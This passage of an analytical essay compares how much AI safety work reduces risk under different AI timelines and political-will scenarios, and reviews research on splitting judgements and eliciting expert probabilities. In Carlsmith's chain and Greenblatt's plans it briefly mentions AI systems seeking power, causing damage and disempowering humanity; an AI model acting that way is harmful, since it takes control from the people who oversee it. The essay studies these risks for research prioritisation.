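Forethought counts the same growth as a reason to expect *larger* reductions in risk if AI arrives late, since the community will have more researchers, money and knowledge by then. The two results are compatible because Forethought's formula compares the best that the community could do with all its resources against a baseline, whereas the top-down check concerns one extra worker. Growth of 10–25% a year for eight years is 1.1 to 2.6 doublings. If each doubling removes 1 percentage point of risk (k = 1), the whole field removes 1.1 to 2.6 more points by 2035, though each member adds less.

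The comparison is closer for a funder than for a researcher, because a funder can invest money and spend it later. A dollar invested at 7% a year would grow to $1.72 by 2035. If the field's spending grew by 10–25% a year over the same period, spending the dollar on the 2027 scenario instead would remove 1.2 to 3.5 times as much risk. Adjusting for value lowers this range to 0.8 to 2.7, so the top-down calculation does not settle which date the funder should favour.

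Forethought's other reasons favour waiting. It thinks a shortage of talent will limit the field more than a shortage of money in the early scenario. New organisations need time to hire and train staff, and the field could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. In the later scenario, funders may also have time to pay for AIs to do research. They could run as many equally skilled copies as they could afford, with no recruitment costs, though people would still have to check the work.

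These considerations apply to large sums, such as tens of billions of dollars. For a funder with $1 million and a good proposal for work on current AI models, the case for 2027 may be as strong as it is for the researchers she would pay.

### Greenblatt's case for early scenarios

Greenblatt set out his reasons in a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He agreed with much of the essay but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Four of his reasons concern leverage:

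- Fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later.
- Less will have changed by the time AI research is automated, so it is easier to design work that fits the situation.
- The risk is higher if AI arrives early, and he thinks most kinds of work achieve more when risk is higher.
- People think more practically about events that are close and concrete.

The growth check includes only the first of these, so accepting the others should raise the estimate for 2027. The second would raise the success probability in a bottom-up estimate, and the third would raise decisiveness. Adding the third to the weights from *Timelines to what?* would double-count the higher risk if the shares of decision importance already reflect it.

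His remaining reasons are about how likely the early scenario is and how well work transfers between scenarios. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, and thinks the reverse is less often true. If leverage is three times as high in the early scenario, someone who considers only these two scenarios and thinks the early one is more than 25% likely should choose early work. If early work also did half as much good as late work in the late scenario, and late work did nothing in the early one, the threshold would fall to about 14%.

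Another commenter on Ord's essay argued instead that short timelines make researchers less likely to solve alignment, so alignment research looks less attractive and attempts to delay advanced AI look more attractive. A low chance of success can offset the advantage of a small field. If one year is too short for an agenda to produce anything, its leverage in the 2027 scenario is zero however few people work on it.

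### Work that improves the future without takeover

Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for trajectory impact, the gain from making a future without takeover better. It thinks humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if AI arrives late, so any improvement is more likely to matter. One reason is that slower progress after automation would make it easier for weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Its main worry is that today's AI may be unusually safe because developers train it on human writing first, and a later design might learn human values less easily.

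A higher chance of survival can't make a large difference by itself. If humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding takeover in the 2027 scenario, the chance in 2045 is at most 100%, so the same improvement is worth at most 1.43 times as much in 2045. Forethought is unsure whether people could achieve larger or smaller improvements then. If they could achieve 30% less, perhaps because they had lost influence over AI projects, that advantage would disappear.

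By contrast, the growth check strongly favors 2027. At 10% a year, a field grows 5.6-fold over the eighteen years from 2027 to 2045. Even if survival were certain in 2045, each doubling of effort would have to do 3.9 times as much good then as in 2027 for one more worker to have equal leverage at both dates. At 25% a year, it would have to do 39 times as much.

Forethought's view could still be right. Researchers have analysed some of the relevant dangers in depth only in the last few years, including coups carried out with AI and a gradual loss of human influence. Another decade or two of study could reveal much better ways to reduce them. But a 3.9-fold improvement is a strong claim, and Forethought does not argue for one in its note. A top-down estimator would need that argument before accepting the recommendation.

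Greenblatt thinks the best objection to his own position is that much of the community's effort should go to making the future better, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He currently rejects both claims, though he says he is very uncertain.

### Scenarios defined by political will

The date may not be the best way to divide up the possibilities. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, divides them by how much political will there is to deal with AI risk, which determines how much time developers can spend on safety. An AI-generated abstract of the post describes five plans:

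- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled increase in AI abilities.
- **Plan B:** the American government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on making its systems safe, then quickly hands the work over to AI.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.
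- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes an effort, so the priority is to build political will.

According to the abstract, Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk range from 7% under plan A to 75% under plan E, a nearly elevenfold difference. By contrast, Mia's and Will's values for the future each differ by less than a factor of two between any two dates. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that a researcher could learn more about her leverage by asking who will act on her work than when AI will arrive.

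Safety work doesn't necessarily reduce risk most in the scenario where risk is highest. Suppose a safety method would prevent a tenth of takeovers if developers used it. Under plan A, where the takeover risk is 7%, developers might have a 90% chance of using it, which would reduce risk by 0.90 × 0.10 × 7 = 0.6 percentage points. Under plan E, with a 5% chance of adoption, it would reduce risk by 0.4 points. In a scenario between the two, with a 40% risk and a 50% chance of adoption, it would reduce risk by 2 points. The adoption figures and the middle scenario are invented, but this pattern could be one reason to concentrate on plans C and D, as Greenblatt recommends, with an emphasis on the staff and leaders of AI companies. His recommendation also depends on how likely each plan is, not only on leverage.

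When scenarios are defined this way, scenario-conditional estimates also miss work that changes which scenario occurs. A campaign that moved one percentage point of probability from plan E to plan A would cut the total risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 percentage points, or 6,800 microdooms. Its leverage within each scenario would be zero, because it would make neither one safer. The same is true of a delay that moves probability from 2027 to 2035 when the scenarios are dates.

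A scenario's date and its level of political will are probably linked. Forethought's 2027 scenario has no binding international agreements, which makes plan A unlikely, and by 2035 governments will have had longer to respond. If the 2027 scenario had a 10% chance of plan A and a 90% chance of plan E, the risk of takeover would be 68%. If the two plans were equally likely in 2035, the risk would be 41%. The 2027 scenario would look much more dangerous, even though the date affected risk only through political will.

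## Does splitting a judgement into parts make it more accurate?

A bottom-up estimate is more accurate than a direct guess only if people judge success, adoption and decisiveness better than they judge the product of the three. Psychologists have compared split and direct judgements since the 1970s, mostly with questions that have a known answer. In their experiments, splitting made estimates of large, unfamiliar quantities much more accurate, but made some other estimates less accurate. There is much less evidence on chains of probabilities, which leverage estimates use.

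### Unknown quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, such as the weight of tobacco produced in the United States in 1969. About half the students estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated its parts, which the researchers then combined. For the number of American families, for example, the parts were the population and the average family size.

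The researchers scored each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. In one group of students, splitting cut the median error on the tobacco question from 103 to 2.1. In the other two groups the improvement was smaller, from 18 to 7.4 and from 9 to 5.7. Across all questions and groups, splitting made the median error worse in one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine.

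Splitting helped most with the questions the students knew least about. The hardest was how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in to win a rock concert (66.5 million). Even the split estimates for it had median errors of 148 and 185.

The researchers had worked out the parts in advance, whereas people estimating leverage usually have to choose their own. In a small follow-up with two questions, 11 students who split the questions themselves did worse on both than 11 who used a ready-made split, but the differences were not statistically significant.

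Nearly twenty years later, MacGregor and Armstrong's *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) tested whether splitting helps only with numbers that are both very large and very uncertain. They recruited 280 people through a student newspaper, randomly assigned them to direct or split questions, and scored them in the same way. The table shows the average errors.

| Quantity | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
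| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
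| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The true values of the top four are all below 5,000, and those of the other six are above 3 million. Splitting made the estimates more accurate for five of the six large numbers, although only three of those improvements were statistically significant. It made them less accurate for three of the four small numbers.

Splitting estimates of large numbers into parts gives a median improvement of about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error score by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly twentyfold because they subtracted the scores instead.

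The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can go wrong. The true answer was 2,800, but the split version started from the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. Participants also disagreed about each part as much as those given the unsplit question disagreed about the whole, so the parts were no easier to judge.

A later review, MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), advises people to split a question only when they can judge the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction. For example, if three factors are each 20% too high, their product is 73% too high.

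Splitting questions into parts did little to reduce people's overconfidence. In the 1994 experiments, people who answered directly expected 39% of their estimates to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. People who answered split questions expected 33% to, but 9% did.

### Probabilities

*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a mathematical model rather than an experiment to study how much random error remains when someone calculates a probability from several others. Random error makes a person give different answers to the same question on different days.

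Suppose an estimator wants to know the overall risk of an AI takeover. She can guess it directly, or she can judge the risk if AI research is automated early, the risk if it is automated late, and the chance of each, and then take the weighted average. Say that early and late are equally likely, the risks are 60% and 20%, and each of her judgements, including the direct guess, has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The error in the average is about 8 points, because the errors in the two risks partly cancel. But if the risks are 90% and 10%, the error is about 11 points, slightly worse than the direct guess, because a wider gap between the risks makes an error in the chance of early automation matter more.

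Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this kind of splitting in two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general-knowledge questions. When the students judged conditional probabilities and the researchers combined them, the resulting answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers thought combining the answers helped because it reduced random error and made the results less extreme.

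Neither advantage applies straightforwardly to leverage. The bottom-up formula counts only the path on which all three steps succeed, so it is not a weighted average of several possibilities. Less extreme answers also don't help when the right answer is extreme, as it is in the example of the ten extra researchers, where the right answer for the short scenario is 0.0005.

The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found only weak evidence that multiplying probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies that compared split forecasts with a control group. Those studies mostly dealt with time series, for instance by having forecasters judge a trend and its seasonal swings separately. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole,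 or if the extra questions tire people.

Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner think that splitting judgements into parts is a key reason the best forecasters succeed. But those forecasters have other good habits too, so we can't tell from their record how much splitting contributes. The post suggests a test in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, spending 20 minutes on each and using a randomly chosen method, which would take them under six hours. A commenter expected that some breakdowns would help and others wouldn't.

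### Lists of possible causes

The answer can also change with how an estimator lists the possibilities. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with seven main branches including the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics estimated how many of 100 such failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw a version with three of the branches missing. They should have assigned all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. People who weren't mechanics made a much larger mistake.

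People also judged a cause to be more important when the researchers split its branch of the diagram in two. The researchers tested whether people's answers were consistent but didn't check them against real breakdowns, so the results don't show which version of the diagram led to the most accurate answers.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A longer description of the same event brings more evidence to mind. "Death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" therefore usually seems more likely than "death by accident", although the two mean the same thing. In the theory,

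> judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

where s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. Unpacking A into sub-cases tends to raise s(A), and unpacking B tends to raise s(B). Judging the sub-cases of A one at a time and adding them up usually gives a still higher total.

The effect on a leverage estimate could be considerable. Suppose an estimator's support is 1 for "catastrophe" and 4 for "no catastrophe", so she judges the risk to be 20%. If she first lists several ways that AI systems could take control, her support for catastrophe might rise to 1.5 and the risk to 27%. If she instead lists ways that disaster could be averted, her support for that side might rise to 6 and the risk would fall to 14%. Decisiveness changes in proportion, so a figure of 50 microdooms would become 68 or 36. (The support values are invented.)

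In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people's estimates for the sub-cases added up to too much, and the excess was larger when they gave probabilities than when they gave frequencies, such as the number of cases in a hundred. But the mechanics gave frequencies and still made the mistake.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Someone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing enough steps that have to happen first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk of AI catastrophe, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver reasoned that Trump would have to pass six stages, with at most a 50% chance at each, and six stages at 50% give a total chance of about 1.6%.

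By late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 75%. Yudkowsky points out that this implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the party convention. Without a market, many people would have thought these figures overconfident.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes.

- People fail to condition on the earlier steps. By the time Trump reached the fifth stage he would have won four times, and a forecaster should think much more highly of a candidate who had done that. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* adds that even people who know this rule find it hard to change their minds far enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.
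- They give each step a moderate probability. If six steps each have a true chance of 95%, the event has a 74% chance of happening. Someone who is reluctant to go above 80% for any step will put it at 26%.
- They leave out other routes to the same result, so they treat a step as necessary when it isn't.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the correct answer, however many steps there are, if every step is necessary and each probability is correct given the steps before it. So Yudkowsky's argument is about the numbers people put in, and a single famous forecast can't show how often they put in bad ones. He also chose this forecast when Trump was already the favourite. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of fifty long shots should expect one of them to win.

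The same mistakes can push an estimate up when the question is whether at least one of many things will happen. If a hundred independent disasters each have a tiny chance of happening, but an estimator never gives a probability below 1%, she will put the chance of at least one happening at 63%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk, which produced the 5% figure for 2070, is probably the best-known estimate in this field that multiplies a long chain of probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

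| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of the systems people deploy seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
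| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith guarded against two of Yudkowsky's three mistakes by writing the steps as conditional probabilities and adding a percentage point or two for other routes. He was also willing to assign a probability as high as 95%. But it is hard to tell whether he updated far enough on the earlier steps. The fifth step, for example, assumes that alignment has proved difficult and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Those systems may be hard to stop for the same reasons they were hard to align. If the chance of permanent disempowerment were then 60% instead of 40%, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%.

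Small changes at every step change the total more. If each of the first five probabilities were 10 percentage points higher, the total would be 12%, and if each were 10 points lower, it would be 1.8%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Outside reviewers' estimates ranged from David Thorstad's 0.00002% to Nate Soares's more than 77%, which is almost four million times higher. An estimate of 77% corresponds to an average of 96% on each of the six steps, and 0.00002% to an average of about 8%. Going through the same steps didn't bring the reviewers to agreement. It would be hard to tell whether it made any of them more accurate, even if they had also guessed directly, because the outcome is still unknown.

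### Chains that leave out a step

The multiple-stage fallacy makes estimates too low, but leaving out a necessary step makes them too high, because it has the same effect as giving that step a probability of 100%. Even experienced mechanics made up for only half of what was missing from their diagram, which suggests that steps are easy to overlook.

Suppose "adoption" in the ten-researcher example means that a company decides to use the method. Its engineers may later simplify the method to save computing power, and there might be only a 40% chance that it still works afterwards. The estimate would then fall from 50 microdooms per researcher to 20. Adding another step with a 50% chance of success, such as staff acting on the method's warnings when a product launch is at stake, would reduce it to 10.

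Another estimator might remember every step but be too cautious about each. If the correct value of each of her three factors is 1.5 times what she wrote down, her estimate is too low by a factor of 3.4. Adding steps makes her less likely to leave something out, but gives her more chances to be too cautious. She can partly check her estimate by splitting one factor further and seeing whether the product of its parts matches her original number. If she first put adoption at 0.5 but its parts multiply to 0.1, the numbers are inconsistent, though the check doesn't show which is wrong.

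### Success, adoption and decisiveness

The experiments used quantities that someone had counted, and most of the parts were things ordinary people knew something about. Adoption is the factor most like these quantities. One 1975 question was what percentage of families owned a camera, and an estimator can similarly ask what percentage of leading AI companies have used earlier safety methods. This helps much less with the 2035 scenario, where the developers may be governments or companies that don't exist yet.

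The rise in success probability is harder to judge because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. In the short scenario, ten extra researchers raised the chance of success from 16% to 18%. If the estimator's errors on those two numbers were independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, far larger than the 2-point rise she is trying to measure. Her two errors would probably be similar and mostly cancel, but she would do better to ask directly what the extra people would change.

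Decisiveness is the quantity least like the questions used in the experiments. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the method, and the risk estimate that decisiveness depends on can change with how the estimator lists the possible disasters.

Yudkowsky's warning also applies differently to these three factors than to Trump's nomination, because some of them are very small. An estimator who prefers moderate probabilities will set the small ones too high. If the correct values are 0.02, 0.5 and 0.05, but she writes 0.05, 0.5 and 0.10, her product will be five times too large.

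Failing to condition on earlier steps can also make an estimate too high or too low. Suppose that AI companies share their models with researchers in half of all worlds. In those worlds a method has a 30% chance of success and a 50% chance of adoption if it works, while in the others both chances are 10%. Multiplying the averages, 20% and 30%, gives 6%, but the correct chance that the method works and is adopted is 8%. For adoption and decisiveness, the estimate is more likely to be too high, as in the earlier example of careful and careless developers.

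Some of these errors matter less when the aim is to compare scenarios. If an estimator underestimates adoption by a third in both the short and the medium scenario, the ratio between them stays the same. A preference for moderate numbers, however, can distort the ratio. If the correct decisiveness figures are 0.05 for the short scenario and 0.02 for the medium one, but she writes 0.06 and 0.04, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.5.

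None of this shows that a top-down estimate would be more accurate. Hardly anyone has a direct intuition about whether one more worker removes 5 microdooms or 50, and such tiny numbers may confuse people as much as very large ones do. MacGregor and Armstrong expected this but tested only large numbers. Top-down estimators avoid the problem by also splitting the question, into how much risk doubling the field would remove and how many people work in it. The experiments compared split judgements with direct ones, so they don't show which of two ways of splitting is more accurate.

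MacGregor's review suggests splitting the same question in more than one way and combining the results. In earlier work with Sarah Lichtenstein, he found that people with two estimates of the same quantity generally settled on a figure between them. An estimator who gets 50 microdooms from one method and 13 from the other, for an agenda she considers typical of the field, might settle on about 25. But if she used the same mistaken baseline risk in both calculations, her combined estimate would contain that mistake too.

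## How the numbers are drawn from people

Nearly every input to a leverage estimate is somebody's judgement, and the number a person gives depends partly on how they are asked. Elicitation means getting people to state their judgements as numbers. In work on leverage, the methods range from one author writing down a guess to tournaments with cash prizes. Most of the published figures come from the less formal methods.

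### Guesses and surveys

Some guesses are easier to check than others. In Forethought's appendix, a reader who doubts Mia's 22% coup risk in the United States can replace it and recalculate the risk of concentrated power. But nobody could work out from the arguments behind her "illegible guesses" why she gives good enough values 57% in the 2027 scenario rather than 50% or 65%, so a reader who doubts that number can only offer another guess.

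Asking more people removes some of the noise in one person's guess. *Timelines to what?*, a post in Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, got its multipliers by, in its own description, "crudely repurposing" medians from a 2024 survey at the funder, then called Open Philanthropy. The post gives neither the wording of the survey question nor the number of respondents, so outsiders can't tell how much the difference between the survey's question and the post's matters, but it could matter a lot. If the survey had asked how to divide a budget between periods, for instance, the answers would already reflect how likely people thought each period was, and multiplying them by a forecast would count those probabilities twice.

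Medians also don't show how one person's answers relate to each other. Suppose three employees compare leverage in an early period and a late period with leverage in the middle period.

| | Early ÷ middle | Late ÷ middle | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employee | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second employee | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Third employee | 10 | 1/10 | 100 |
| Median | 3 | 1/3 | 3 |

The median employee thinks leverage is three times as high in the early period as in the late one, but someone who saw only the medians of the first two columns would conclude that it is nine times as high.

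*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a public survey that asked a blog's readers to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. The survey drew 61 responses, and the author kept 50, mostly rejecting people who failed a comprehension question. The median respondent valued a researcher as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. The author rounded this to $100,000, and a commenter noted that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs only a quarter or a fifth of that. Another replied that the comparison doesn't show MATS should grow, since the last person admitted is usually worse than the typical graduate, whom the survey had specified. Its readers wanted an estimate for that last person.

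### Comparing projects in pairs

People may find it easier to say that one project is ten times as valuable as another than to put a value on either. Nuño Sempere ran two experiments on this. In one of them, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers from the effective altruism movement to compare 15 documents, ranging from a forum comment to Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed them two documents at a time, and they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. Each researcher spent one to two hours on the task.

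The app prevented circular rankings, but the ratios could still conflict. Misha Yagudin judged one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratios make the first 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but he put it at 33 times when he compared the two directly. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent, and one of his ratios still came out as 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

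The six researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order but disagreed far more about the size of the gaps in value. One rated the top document about 100,000 times as valuable as the bottom one, and another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. A funder could use such rankings to pick the best project from a list, but she needs the ratios to multiply leverage by the probability of a scenario. Sempere had hoped to use the combined answers to build a unit of research value, but decided to improve the method first. A later forum post, *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, addresses the statistical problem of turning such comparisons into values.

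The second experiment used nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, describes the procedure, which took the six participants two to three hours each:

1. They read a short briefing on the grants.
2. They compared the grants in pairs, giving 90% ranges.
3. They estimated the values again with a tree. It compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and the reference grants with a year of work by the safety researcher Paul Christiano.
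4. They looked at both results and gave a best guess.
5. They discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again.

In many cases, one person's ranges for the same grant in steps 2 and 3 did not overlap. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one of them must miss the truth, and for accurate 90% ranges that should happen at most one time in five. (One participant put a year of Christiano's work at a 0.03% reduction in existential risk, or 300 microdooms.)

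After the discussion, the participants mostly agreed in the sense that their ranges overlapped, but one range for the first grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, wide enough to overlap with almost any other. Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and noted that social pressure could also explain it. He suggested having a separate group make its own estimates and comparing the two sets.

For important decisions, Sempere now prefers to estimate each step on the path to impact, because other people can check the steps. His estimate for GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, contains two mistakes that readers can find because he wrote the steps down. He gave a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be built in Britain and a 90% chance that DeepMind would build it. He guessed that GovAI would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.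 Multiplying the three probabilities by this 5-point increase gives a risk reduction of 16 basis points, but he published 8.1 because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the numbers with ranges, he reported 52 basis points, but the ranges he lists give an average of about 5, so he probably misplaced a decimal point.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get a group's judgement without the drawbacks of a meeting.

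1. A facilitator sends the same questions to every expert, who answers alone and gives reasons.
2. The facilitator returns a summary, usually the median, the spread and the reasons, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers.
4. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity stops people from following whoever is most senior. Answering alone first preserves differences that discussion would blur. After his first experiment, Sempere proposed a similar process in which participants also make their own answers consistent before they talk. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI models forecast, also separated the stages. Its 39 superforecasters worked alone for about half of a nine-day exercise, after which they could see one another's forecasts and reasons.

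The Delphi method can be used on questions with no known answer, so it is a natural choice for estimating leverage. It depends on experts who know different things and who change their minds in response to arguments. The first condition is doubtful in a small field where most people have read the same few posts. The facilitator can check the second by asking everyone who moves towards the median which argument moved them. An expert who can't name one has probably just followed the group. A panel can also agree perfectly on a mistaken baseline risk, because the procedure doesn't check its answers against real outcomes.

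### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, makes that comparison by giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

1. Each expert answers a set of seed questions whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each one she gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance that the truth lies below them.
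2. The organiser calculates a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The organiser also calculates an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration is below a cutoff.
5. The organiser averages the experts' answers to the real question using these weights.

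With 20 seed questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's ranges about twice. An expert whose ranges miss three times on one side and twice on the other might still score 0.27 for calibration. An expert with six misses on each side would score about one in a million, and her narrow ranges could not make up for that low score.

Seed questions about leverage are hard to find. An organiser could test experts on adoption by asking how many leading AI companies will use a certain safety method by next summer, but there is no similar question for decisiveness because nobody has a list of averted catastrophes. Skill is also slow to measure, since it takes around 100 questions to tell accurate forecasters from lucky ones, according to *The forecasting proficiency test*. Even a large tournament on existential risk had known outcomes for only 38 of its 172 questions when the Forecasting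 Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed them. Those 38 were short-term questions on subjects such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy, so an organiser who used them as seeds would have to assume that skill at answering them carries over to estimating leverage.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the true answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for questions that nobody can settle, such as the effect of a policy compared with what would have happened without it.

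1. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into separate teams.
2. Each forecaster answers the question.
3. The organiser pays each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other team's median.

A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth does best by trying to find the truth herself. She also gets paid without waiting for the outcome. If experts had to wait, they would have a reason to report low risks, because they could use the money only if no catastrophe happened.

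But the teams could also agree on a lazy answer. If everyone expects everyone else to write zero, writing zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this stops working if the forecasters know that at least one of them will always make an effort, and expect careful people to reach the same answer. They recommend large teams, partly so that useful information doesn't stay with one person. If each of the 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact in an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But a large team doesn't help when an AI company employee knows from a private meeting that her company will never use a method, and the scoring rewards her for leaving this out of her forecast.

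The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. In a randomised study, 1,284 people forecast ten outcomes a few weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and the oil price. One group could win money for accuracy, one for matching a panel of superforecasters and one only by lottery. On the main measure, the matching group was as accurate as the accuracy group, and both did better than the lottery group. On another measure, the matching group was slightly less accurate than the accuracy group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) points out that the participants were predicting a separate panel of proven forecasters, which differs from two ordinary groups predicting each other.

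In the second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. This shows that the method can give stable answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers were right, because the teams read much of the same research and earned money by agreeing. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by only 15% on average.

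*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests using the same approach to judge how much various options would reduce existential risk, which is close to asking about leverage. The trouble is that a forecaster has to believe the other team's median will be near the truth. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, she cares both about being right and about the prize, and reports

> (α × her own estimate + π × the median she expects) ÷ (α + π)

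where α is how much she cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. Suppose she believes an agenda removes 50 microdooms per worker, but expects the other team to rely on a published figure of 13. If π is four times α, she reports (50 + 4 × 13) ÷ 5 = 20.4. A larger prize would pull her even closer to 13.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of rewarding answers that nobody can verify, and found the evidence for them too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. People often don't understand how the more complex schemes turn answers into payments, and an incentive can't work if people don't understand it. Lehmann's framework also assumes that respondents don't care how their answers are used, but safety researchers do care, because their funding may depend on those answers.

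### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest attempt to get people with opposing views on existential risk to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters went through a four-stage process over four months in 2022. Some were superforecasters and the others were specialists in existential risks. The tournament rewarded them for giving persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

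Few people changed their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist's final estimate was a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

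In comments on the announcement, some participants blamed the format. One recalled other people's hasty notes, anonymous usernames and waits of more than a week for feedback, by which time the reasoning behind a forecast was forgotten. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls. Someone else wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. One commenter noted that about half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. In Sempere's grants experiment, by contrast, an hour's conversation was enough for participants to converge, but they were friends or colleagues whose judgement he trusted, and they weren't divided into opposing camps.

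An organiser who asks both safety researchers and generalists about leverage should therefore expect two clusters of answers, and should publish both. In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This could mean that the lower estimates are more accurate. It could also mean that people assume others think as they do, in which case anyone with typical views will predict the group well.

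### One belief in three wordings

Some of the disagreement in any survey comes from the question. Suppose a respondent considers the 2035 scenario. She thinks the risk of takeover is 20%, and that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 1 percentage point. She accepts the earlier figures of 10,000 researcher-years so far, 1,100 current workers and nine years left. Her answer still depends on the wording:

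| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| By what percentage would the risk fall if the field did twice as much research in total by 2035? | 5% |
| By how many percentage points would the risk fall if 1,100 more people joined today and stayed, and the field otherwise kept its current size? | 0.58 |
| By how many percentage points would the risk fall if 1,100 more people joined today and stayed, and the field otherwise grew by 25% a year? | 0.33 |

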